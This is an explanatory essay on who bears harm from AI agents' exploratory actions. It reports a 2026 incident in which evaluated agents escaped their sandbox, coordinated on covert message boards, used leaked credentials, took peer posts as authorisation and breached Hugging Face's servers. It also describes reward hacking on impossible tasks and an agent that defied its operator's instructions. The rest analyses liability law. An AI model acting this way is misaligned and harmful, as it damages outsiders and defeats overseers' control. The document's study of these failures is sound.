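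The argument also assumes that the company can undo a bad result by going back to the old version, which is true of a worse feed but not of brain damage from low blood sugar. When an action carries that kind of risk, the hospital can keep its usual treatment while it looks for safer ways to gather evidence, so it doesn't have to choose between a trial and an untested release. If it still wants to run the trial, it should get each patient's explicit consent beforehand, as the EU AI Act requires for some real-world tests, and treat no answer as a refusal.

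## Trial actions that reached outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face had not agreed to the test and did not know about it. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, but that relationship did not cover the test, so Hugging Face was in effect a third party. OpenAI was trainer, deployer and operator at once, because it had trained the agents, set their tasks and decided what they could reach. But different teams within OpenAI made the key decisions, weeks apart.

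The case had two stages, which some reports merge. From May, models in training learned to get around their restrictions, and at least one used a stranger's account. The break-in came in July, during an evaluation, which measures what a model can do without training it. The agents were gathering information they expected to help with their tasks, so a lower sampling temperature would probably not have stopped them.

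### What OpenAI's training rewarded

The problems began with tasks that agents could not complete as assigned. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, describes a training run on 8 May in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. The agent could not open the files because it had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent did have access to Artifactory, a program that OpenAI hosted so that agents could install software, and it tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch the files.

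Four days later, another agent could not reach a protein database file and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Agents that came across such notes added their own, and they came to use Artifactory as a message board. On 13 May, an agent looking for the same file used a Hugging Face user's access token, which works like a password and was already exposed online. This trial action, taken during training, reached an outsider's account two months before the break-in. By 26 May, agents had also made Artifactory fetch web pages.

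Agents received a positive reward for some of this behaviour. One agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but its interface had no way to set the time. It discovered that its browser had full control of the computer and used this to alter the site's program and change the time. Another agent had to recreate a hidden software library by comparing outputs, but it exploited a flaw in the test to copy the library into its answer. When agents cannot do a task as set, only attempts that break the rules can succeed, so the reward reinforces rule-breaking.

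OpenAI later found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model in the break-in. In its summary of the case, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI (2026) claims only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. That caution is justified, because a rising rate in one training run doesn't show what the model would have done without the faulty tasks. Training the same model without those tasks and comparing the two versions would be a firmer test.

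The trainer was best placed to correct the reward. OpenAI says that the size of its training runs and unstable infrastructure make it difficult to ensure that every task is solvable. It can also reward agents for reporting broken tasks, and now does so more widely. Suppose a success earns 1, stopping earns 0, and breaking out of the environment leads to a success 2% of the time. On an impossible task, breaking out has an expected reward of 0.02, so training favours it over stopping. If a report earned 0.3, training would favour reporting instead. But an agent with a 20% chance of solving a hard task honestly would then also do better to report it as broken. The trainer therefore has to reward only correct reports, and it can break some tasks on purpose so that it knows which reports are correct.

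### The June alert and the July restart

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tests of hacking skill. In each, the agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. On 26 June, agents taking these tests gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The table shows what people knew before and after that, according to OpenAI.

| Date | Who | What they knew | What happened |
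|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI | An agent was using a message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | OpenAI now says that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call responders | An ExploitGym run was scanning the internal network and using Artifactory as a message board | They advised that the run did not have to stop |
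| 5–6 July | OpenAI's incident responders and their leaders | Agents had taken control of Artifactory; the leaders were not aware of the message board | They took Artifactory offline, closed the known routes and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | OpenAI | The same | It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Someone had broken into its systems | It disclosed the break-in publicly |
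| 19–20 July | OpenAI's security team | An alert on the 19th led to evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face | It began stopping the evaluations and told Hugging Face |

The 27 June alert was probably the best chance to prevent the break-in. The monitoring tool had worked, and the responders had traced the activity to the right evaluation. Stopping the run would have delayed some measurements. Because it was allowed to continue, agents controlled a shared server for another week, until their traffic put it out of service late on 4 July.

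OpenAI has since changed the rule for its most severe alerts. Responders could previously explain the activity and still let it continue, but they should now pause it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The responders in June had already confirmed that their alert was real, so the new rule would have required a pause if the alert had counted as one of the most severe.

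The restart on 7 July is harder to judge. OpenAI had repaired the flaw that made agents administrators and removed the login details they shared. But the main model had trained while the message board existed and agents could reach the internet through Artifactory, so its agents were likely to look for both again. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached an outside website. That afternoon, they started a new message board by writing messages in folder names.

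Staff had seen the earlier board in May and June, but the leaders handling the July incident did not know about it, so they could treat the problem as a faulty server and consider it solved once the server had been rebuilt. Before a run is restarted after an incident, whoever approves the restart should ask every team that has observed the agents what it saw.

### The break-in

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, sent three researchers to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model,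 and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials online and shared them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on dozens of the company's servers, took private data and downloaded four private code repositories. No person had told them to do this.

Impossible tasks were again a large part of the cause. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models before the incident, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

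More than 198 tasks may be impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit with the specified flaw, compared with the 22% that OpenAI's models had never solved. OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, so earlier agents may have passed some impossible tasks by an unintended route.

OpenAI's own records identified the 198 tasks, so it could have left them out. The argument for keeping them is that a new model shows a new ability by solving a task no earlier model could. But OpenAI could have run them separately, with less working time and closer monitoring, and given the agents a way to report that they were stuck.

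Accounts of the motive differ. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the agents as breaking in to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the board. The agents mainly wanted to know how the scorer worked, because they expected it to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. Hiding the answers better would not have removed this motive. OpenAI had not implemented the transcript check, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

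The agents also treated one another's messages as permission. OpenAI describes one agent that paused after writing that it should not harm real infrastructure outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as if it had authorisation. Other agents refused to take part. Asking before a risky action protects people only if the agent can tell who has the authority to approve it.

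### What the outside investigators could check

The independent report is good evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and estimated that these covered just over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. They could also compare the transcripts with a copy of the board.

The report is much weaker evidence about what OpenAI's staff decided. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed on seven questions, all about the models, the agents' behaviour and the test. Training, OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident were out of scope. OpenAI is therefore the only source for who saw what in May, the advice on 27 June, the restart, and the evidence that probing increased during training.

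The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and could not run the main model themselves. There was too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that took some time to notice, and the investigators could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

METR took no payment, though Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators also acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that they took this into account when drafting. They stand by their conclusions and say OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, apart from the removals they point out.

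### Who could have prevented it most easily

Several outside parties could have made the break-in harder. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, could have found the software's flaws earlier, but OpenAI reported the first of them only on 6 July. Each Hugging Face user with an exposed credential could have protected one account, but the agents had 14 to choose from. Hugging Face could have built more secure servers, though it did detect and contain the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. None of these parties knew that tens of thousands of agents were about to start looking for a way out.

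OpenAI did know this, and it had easier options. It could have monitored the written reasoning of the agents in these evaluations, as it already did for many models in training and most of its internal coding agents. It estimates that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it made this estimate after improving its methods for reviewing transcripts with the incident in mind, so the system might do less well on an unfamiliar problem. Still, the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and one described the attack as "arguably unauthorized".

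OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. That is a good reason to remove filters that block hacking, since a model that refuses to hack would score low however skilled it was. But it doesn't justify going without monitoring, which affects the score only if someone has to intervene.

OpenAI also found that running agents with the instructions and software of its public products can make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure. A hundredfold reduction in 700 attacking agents would still leave seven. A single agent found the credentials that made the attack possible, so instructions are a poor substitute for being able to stop a run.

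### Other cases at Anthropic and OpenAI

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations.

Some escapes, like one at OpenAI in September, need only a mistake in the set-up. Whoever sets up the environment can usually prevent the harm from these most easily, by checking before the first run that the agent's commands cannot reach an outside address. This is much easier than finding an unknown flaw in a program like Artifactory. If a laboratory hires a contractor to run its tests, the contractor is best placed to make this check. The laboratory still has to tell the contractor what the model can do, and should ask for proof of the check before handing the model over.

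In another case, an agent followed a benchmark's instructions instead of its operator's. OpenAI describes an internal evaluation on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the agent to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. Under the benchmark's instructions, participants submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The agent spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and submitted its results there.

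The harm was small because a public project's maintainers can reject an unwanted submission. The maintainers had no reason to expect their instructions to override OpenAI's, so only OpenAI could reasonably have prevented the incident. OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the problems it had seen, and restored access under monitoring.

### How long outsiders waited to hear

Agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the break-in had affected its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible.

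Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found. A smaller organisation might not have noticed the intrusion, and its stolen credentials would have kept working until someone warned it.

The other outsiders in the July incident were less badly affected, but those whose accounts were entered still needed to know. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models hacked four other services. OpenAI gives a narrower description, in which agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services, two of them only to read data.

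OpenAI then searched its older records for similar events. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that the search covers about 50 petabytes of data, and OpenAI expected it to take months. An organisation whose systems agents entered in May could therefore have waited four months for a notice. A trainer could shorten this delay by keeping a separate log of every outside address its agents contact, since searching that log would be much faster than rereading entire transcripts.

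ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences, and to release the details of the attack so that others could study them. OpenAI published its technical report a month later.

### Pauses and training without the internet

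On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its agents' training environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The company also paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI had difficulty finding everything that had to stop. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July the company found another version still in use.

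In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer. It also began to require monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol are trained or evaluated with tools.

These changes did not prevent another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before restarting training.

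OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that agents practise on an "offline world", a stored collection of web pages. OpenAI plans to keep them offline until better safeguards justify more access. It has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve, so it can restore access whenever it judges them good enough.

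Outsiders have confirmed only part of the repair work. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses that a pilot review had found earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

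Training offline protects third parties from trial actions while a model is learning. But many of these models will later browse websites and use apps for customers, and stored pages can't show how a live service reacts to an unexpected command. So some of those reactions will appear only after release, when the model is doing a task set by a customer on a website that may belong to a third party.

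## How the cost of harm should be divided

If an agent's trial action wipes a stranger's database, the stranger bears the loss unless someone else has to pay. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have proposed several principles for deciding who should pay. The principles can assign the loss to different parties, because the party that controls a trial is not always the one that profits from it or the one that can afford the damage.

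### Four principles

One principle is that the party in control of an action should answer for it. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, applies this to machine learning by tracing the choices people made at each stage, such as the developer's objective and training data, the deployer's safeguards and the user's instructions. Each party's responsibility depends on how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. For trial actions, most of the responsibility would usually fall on the trainer, which sets the reward and how random the actions are.

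Under a different principle, which comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, the cost should fall on the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. According to FindLaw, he proposed in 1970 that tort law, under which people claim compensation for injury and damage, should do justice and also minimise the combined cost of accidents, precautions, insurance and administration. Lawfare argues that for AI agents this "least cost avoider" is generally the developer, because it chooses the training data, model design and safeguards. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that economic studies tend to agree, and that operators can do less to prevent harm as systems become more autonomous.

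The cost could also go to the party that gains from the knowledge. Hilbert criticises the assumption that the public tests AI products for their developers "for free", since somebody suffers when a test goes wrong. He wants developers that learn this way to compensate people quickly. But later users also gain from the knowledge, so this principle supports charging them a little more.

Finally, the cost could go to whoever can best pay it or insure against it. Trout cites the view that developers and manufacturers are better able to absorb or spread costs. On its own, this principle would make a rich company pay for accidents it could neither foresee nor prevent.

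### A worked example

Suppose a vendor's coding agent takes 10,000 trial actions at a deployer's company, and each has a 1-in-2,000 chance of doing $40,000 of damage to a third party:

expected harm = 10,000 × (1/2,000) × $40,000 = $200,000

For $60,000, the vendor can build a filter that stops 80% of these accidents. For $150,000, the deployer can have staff review the actions, which stops 90%. The table assumes that the review would also catch 90% of the accidents the filter missed.

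| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Remaining expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Filter | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Review | $150,000 | $20,000 | $170,000 |
| Both | $210,000 | $4,000 | $214,000 |

The filter alone is best, although the review would prevent more accidents. Adding the review to the filter would cost $150,000 and save a further $36,000, which would make the total cost higher than with no precautions.

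The vendor is therefore the cheapest cost avoider. If the deployer had to pay for the harm and had no influence over the vendor, it would buy the review and the total would be $170,000. The deployer would do better to pay the vendor for a filter, at any price below $130,000. The two companies can make that bargain because they already have a contract, but the third party can't because she doesn't know the trials are happening.

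The cheapest cost avoider may be different for other harms. The deployer might be able to remove the agent's access to a live database in five minutes, while the vendor would need months to train the agent to leave it alone. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue similarly distinguishes between uses of AI. He thinks either the developer or the adviser may be the cheapest cost avoider for negligent financial or legal advice.

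### Fault-based and strict liability

Even with the filter, 10,000 trials cause one accident on average, and somebody has to bear that $40,000.

Under fault-based liability, or negligence, a party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In economic terms, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it would prevent. The filter costs $60,000 and prevents $160,000 of harm, so a vendor that left it out would be at fault. The deployer would not be at fault for skipping the review, which would prevent only $36,000 of harm once the filter was running. With the filter in place, neither party is at fault, so the victim bears the remaining $40,000 of harm.

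Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The vendor would still build the filter, because $60,000 plus $40,000 is less than $200,000, but it would also compensate the victim. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) bases its test on the cheapest cost avoider. A court that can identify this party doesn't have to determine the right amount of care, because a party that pays for both precautions and accidents has good reason to do so itself.

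Negligence and strict liability lead to the same filter but different numbers of trials. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explains the difference with careful drivers who still sometimes hit pedestrians. Under negligence, these drivers don't pay for the extra accidents that come with extra miles, so they drive too much. Under strict liability, they drive only when the trip is worth more to them than its expected accident cost.

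In the worked example, each filtered trial causes $4 of expected harm. Suppose another 10,000 trials would teach the vendor something worth $25,000, and the filter costs nothing extra to run. Under negligence the vendor gains $25,000 by running them, while strangers bear $40,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability it runs them only if:

value of what the trials teach > 10,000 × $4

A strong reason to prefer strict liability for exploration is that a court would struggle to decide whether a company had run 10,000 trials too many, though it can check whether a filter was running.

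The argument for strict liability is weaker when the victims are customers. Shavell shows that negligence works well for customers who judge the risk correctly, because they count it as part of the price and buy less of a risky product. If they underestimate the risk, they buy too much. Strict liability avoids this because the price includes the expected compensation, except for harms such as death, which money can't compensate. Users can rarely tell which of an agent's actions are trials, so they will probably misjudge the risk. A business customer that knows the exploration settings and has negotiated a discount for accepting them needs strict liability much less.

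### Objections to strict liability

Strict liability can prevent useful trials when other people receive much of the benefit. If the extra 10,000 trials were worth $25,000 to the vendor and $30,000 to later users and rival developers, the total benefit of $55,000 would make them worth running, but a vendor that had to pay $40,000 in compensation would not run them. In an economic model, Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) find that raising the manufacturer's liability may slow the spread of AI. Langlais and Li (2025) study a monopoly that develops robots and find that extensive strict liability is never the dominant choice. These results are a good reason not to apply strict liability to every AI product, but they don't justify leaving strangers uncompensated when the vendor's trials harm them. If the trials benefit the public, a government could subsidise them while still requiring the vendor to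 compensate victims.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability can greatly increase what people pay to insure against injury. If the increase is more than the added safety is worth to them, the rule harms the people it should protect. For example, patients might pay for the vendor's liability cover through higher hospital charges when their own health insurance would have covered the same injury for less. The objection has little force when a stranger's agent breaks into a company's servers, because the company pays nothing towards the agent's price.

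Courts have usually reserved strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that the second condition is wrong. If courts applied that condition to live exploration, developers would stop paying for the harm from careful trials once such trials became common, just as the total harm was growing.

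Victims may also be able to limit the harm. A customer whose files an agent deletes could have kept a backup, but she has less reason to if the vendor always pays. The usual solution is to reduce or refuse compensation when the victim was careless. Shavell proves that no rule based only on the harm and on how careful each side was can give both sides the right incentives, because each would have to bear the whole loss to choose the right amount of activity. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whose activity matters more. In live exploration, the developer's usually does, because the developer decides how many trials to run and the victim may not know about any of them.

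### Defendants who cannot pay

Liability doesn't deter a company from causing damage it could never pay for. Suppose the $200,000 of expected harm came from a 1-in-1,000 chance of a single $200 million accident. A vendor with $20 million in assets can lose only $20 million, so its expected payment is $20,000. The filter would reduce this by $16,000 but cost $60,000, so the vendor would not build it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

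Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. Suppose the vendor must buy $200 million of cover and the insurer bases the premium on the risk. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, the premium is $200,000 without the filter and $40,000 with it, and the $160,000 saving covers the cost of the filter. But if the insurer charges the same premium either way, the vendor has no reason to build the filter. This weakening of the incentive to take care is called moral hazard.

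*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers overcome moral hazard. Some have enforced safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged superficial compliance. Trout concludes that insurers can help most with catastrophic accidents that do not involve a company's own customers, since companies face little market penalty for these. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which he says did not fund the research.

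Trout's earlier paper models AI liability on nuclear power liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for radiation damage from a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Trout proposes that developers of the most advanced AI models be strictly liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. They would have to carry insurance up to a cap set well above what they could pay themselves. Victims could sue only the developer, which would reduce litigation and keep premiums down.

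Making the developer the only defendant works when the same company trains, deploys and operates the system, as OpenAI did during the Hugging Face break-in. It would work badly in the hospital example, because the hospital could raise the dose cap without paying for any resulting harm.

Insurers would also have to price the risk. Experts at an October 2026 panel said this would be difficult because AI is changing quickly and different companies' systems may have the same weaknesses (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). One flaw could then lead to claims from several companies at once. Because past trials provide little evidence about rare disasters, Trout expects insurers to model how accidents could happen, as nuclear insurers do, and to inspect the companies they cover.

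A compensation fund could pay victims who can't prove what went wrong. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes these no-fault schemes as a fast way to compensate people harmed by AI agents. Hilbert mentions the US vaccine fund, which collects a tax on every dose and pays about 60% of its awards through settlements, without any finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A levy of $4 per trial action would cover the expected harm in the worked example and give the vendor a reason to run fewer trials. But if the levy were the same for every vendor, none would have a reason to build a better filter, so it should depend on each vendor's safeguards.

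### Punitive damages for disasters nobody could pay for

Some disasters would be too large for any insurer to cover, or would leave nobody to compensate. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes charging developers for this risk in advance, through punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's actual loss) in smaller cases. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), he combines these damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

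Suppose each training run with live tools has a 1-in-100 chance of a $1 million accident and a 1-in-a-million chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $100,000 per run, and no developer could pay for it afterwards. A court can charge for it whenever the smaller accident happens:

punitive damages = $100,000 / (1/100) = $10 million

The developer then pays $11 million for a $1 million accident. Its expected payment per run is $110,000, which equals the combined expected cost of both risks.

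The weakness is the estimate of the disaster's probability. If it were 1 in 10 million, the right award would be $1 million, and no court could tell from experience which probability was correct. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents while leaving the large risk unchanged. Weil acknowledges this danger and would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. A better barrier between training agents and outside computers would probably meet this condition, but a filter that only stopped agents from accessing one company's servers would not.

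In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil also argues against van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who would use liability mainly to fill gaps until regulators act. He would give it a larger role, which would make companies consider risks that no regulator has identified. But only a regulator or someone inside the company can stop a dangerous trial before it hurts anyone.

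### Whether learning leaves nobody responsible

Strict liability settles who pays, but it may seem unfair to blame a developer for an action it could not have predicted. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harms learning machines cause. He starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the candle did not behave as users could expect.

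Matthias argues that this division of responsibility between manufacturer and operator does not work for reinforcement learning. The system keeps changing after the sale, so neither party can predict what it will do. It also learns by trial and error, so errors are part of how it works. One of his examples is a lift system that learns from traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. Matthias thinks neither party had enough control to be blamed.

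Matthias's own description of exploration suggests a reply. He writes that the creator of such a system cannot eliminate errors and "must explicitly permit them". A person who permits errors, knowing that some will occur, can be asked to justify that decision. The lift manufacturer could have programmed the system to send a lift to anyone who had waited five minutes, whatever it had learned. If the manufacturer left out this limit, it is responsible for the omission.

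Hilbert argues more generally that a developer who builds randomness into a system is responsible for the range of results it makes possible. The developer is like someone who makes a die, choosing the probabilities but not any particular roll. The engineers who set ε in the dosing system couldn't know which patients would get a random ten-unit dose within a day, but they could calculate beforehand that about one in ten would.

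Matthias rejects statistical predictions as an answer because they don't guarantee that a machine will be free of errors. He is right that the engineers did not choose the dose for a particular patient, but responsibility for the trial doesn't require that they did. A hospital that gave a dangerous drug to one patient in ten by lottery could not excuse itself by saying that the lottery had picked the patients.

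The reply is less convincing for harms that nobody could have foreseen. Hilbert says that the chain of human intentions behind a machine's output never breaks, but a long enough chain would include people who had no reason to expect the harm. His own foreseeability test excludes them, and it may sometimes exclude everyone. The victim would still need compensation, which strict liability or a fund can provide without blaming anyone.

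### When blame falls on the nearest person

The opposite mistake is to blame somebody who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation instead.

Elish's example of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident shows how this happens. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged the level. Managers had also left a problem with a clogged pipe unsolved for weeks.

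In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's original automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time, was off while Uber's software was driving. The driver may have been careless, but Uber had relied on her to stay alert through long periods with nothing to do, which people do badly. Keeping the automatic braking on would have been a far more reliable precaution.

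Operators don't always get the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of investigation, and that the machine had indicated to its operators that no dose had been delivered. Before announcing a cause, a company that investigates a harmful trial should therefore find out what the operator could see and change.

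Segal (2026) argues that tort law makes a similar mistake by focusing on the people who use a system instead of those who control its training data, design and monitoring. The nurse in the hospital example should therefore answer only for approvals she had a real chance to refuse. In the worked example, the deployer's review stops 90% of accidents because the deployer spends $150,000 on it. If the deployer spent $15,000 and gave the whole job to one employee, that employee would miss many more accidents, and the deployer should bear most of the blame for those.

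## What the law says about who pays

A victim who wants compensation for a harmful trial action must claim under laws written mainly for defective goods, careless people and human hackers. Two recent EU laws deal expressly with systems that keep learning. In the United States, senators have proposed rules for agents, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

### Tests on people under the EU AI Act

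The AI Act of 2024 is a safety law that regulators enforce with fines. It doesn't itself give victims a claim for damages. The Act calls the developer a "provider". Its term "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors, product manufacturers and authorised representatives, so an operator under the Act may never have run an agent.

Article 60 lets providers test some high-risk systems on real people before release. As passed in 2024, it covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. Suppose a vendor wants to test a recruitment system at a large employer. The system sometimes shortlists an applicant it would normally reject, to find out how she does at interview, and another applicant loses a place on the shortlist as a result. Before the test begins, the vendor must submit a plan to the national regulator. If the regulator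 doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision.

The test may last up to six months, and the vendor can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the regulator and explains why. Under Article 61, participants must give informed consent beforehand. The vendor must tell them the test's purpose and length, how to withdraw, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

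It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions effectively. The employer can put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist while the job is open, but this helps little once someone else has been hired, so the employer should have a person review every rejection before it becomes final. An insulin dose could not meet this condition. Medical devices have their own EU rules on clinical investigations. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act would have extended Article 60 to medical devices, so a hospital should check the amended article before planning a test.

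If the test causes damage, Article 60 makes the provider liable "under applicable Union and national liability law". This identifies who has to pay, but whether the victim has a valid claim depends on other laws. The applicant who lost an interview, for example, would still have to prove that losing it harmed her.

Article 60 fits a planned test of a nearly finished product much better than it fits training. The Act exempts research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. It defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. When a coding agent enters a stranger's server during training, the developer is not checking whether the agent complies, and coding is not one of the uses listed in Annex III. A regulator could argue that training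 with live internet access amounts to real-world testing, but the developer would have the stronger argument.

The rules for the most capable general-purpose models have a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the Article 55 duty to report serious incidents begins only once a model is on the market. OpenAI had never released the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, but the duty may have applied to the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was available in the EU.

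Many of the other duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 60 and 61 are in a separate chapter, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026.

### When learning changes an approved system

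Article 15, one of the postponed provisions, requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. For example, a recruitment system that wrongly rejects every applicant from a certain college can't correct the mistake from its new data unless it shortlists a few of them as a trial. Article 15 can therefore give a provider a reason to explore, but it sets no limit on the harm a trial may do to other applicants.

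A provider has to assess a high-risk system before release, and for most Annex III uses it does this itself. It must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, learned changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This is much like the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

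Suppose the vendor's documents state that the recruitment system will adjust the weight it gives work experience each week, and that its error rates for men and women will stay within two percentage points of each other. An update within those limits needs no new assessment. If the system learns to penalise career breaks and the gap between men and women grows to ten points, the vendor has to assess it again. If the vendor had written only that the system would "improve with use", it would have specified almost nothing in advance.

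A deployer can also take on the provider's duties. An employer that retrains the system on its own records counts as the provider under Article 25 if the retraining substantially modifies the system and the system is still high-risk.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Victims in the EU will often have to rely on the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It clearly covers software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which doesn't clearly cover software.

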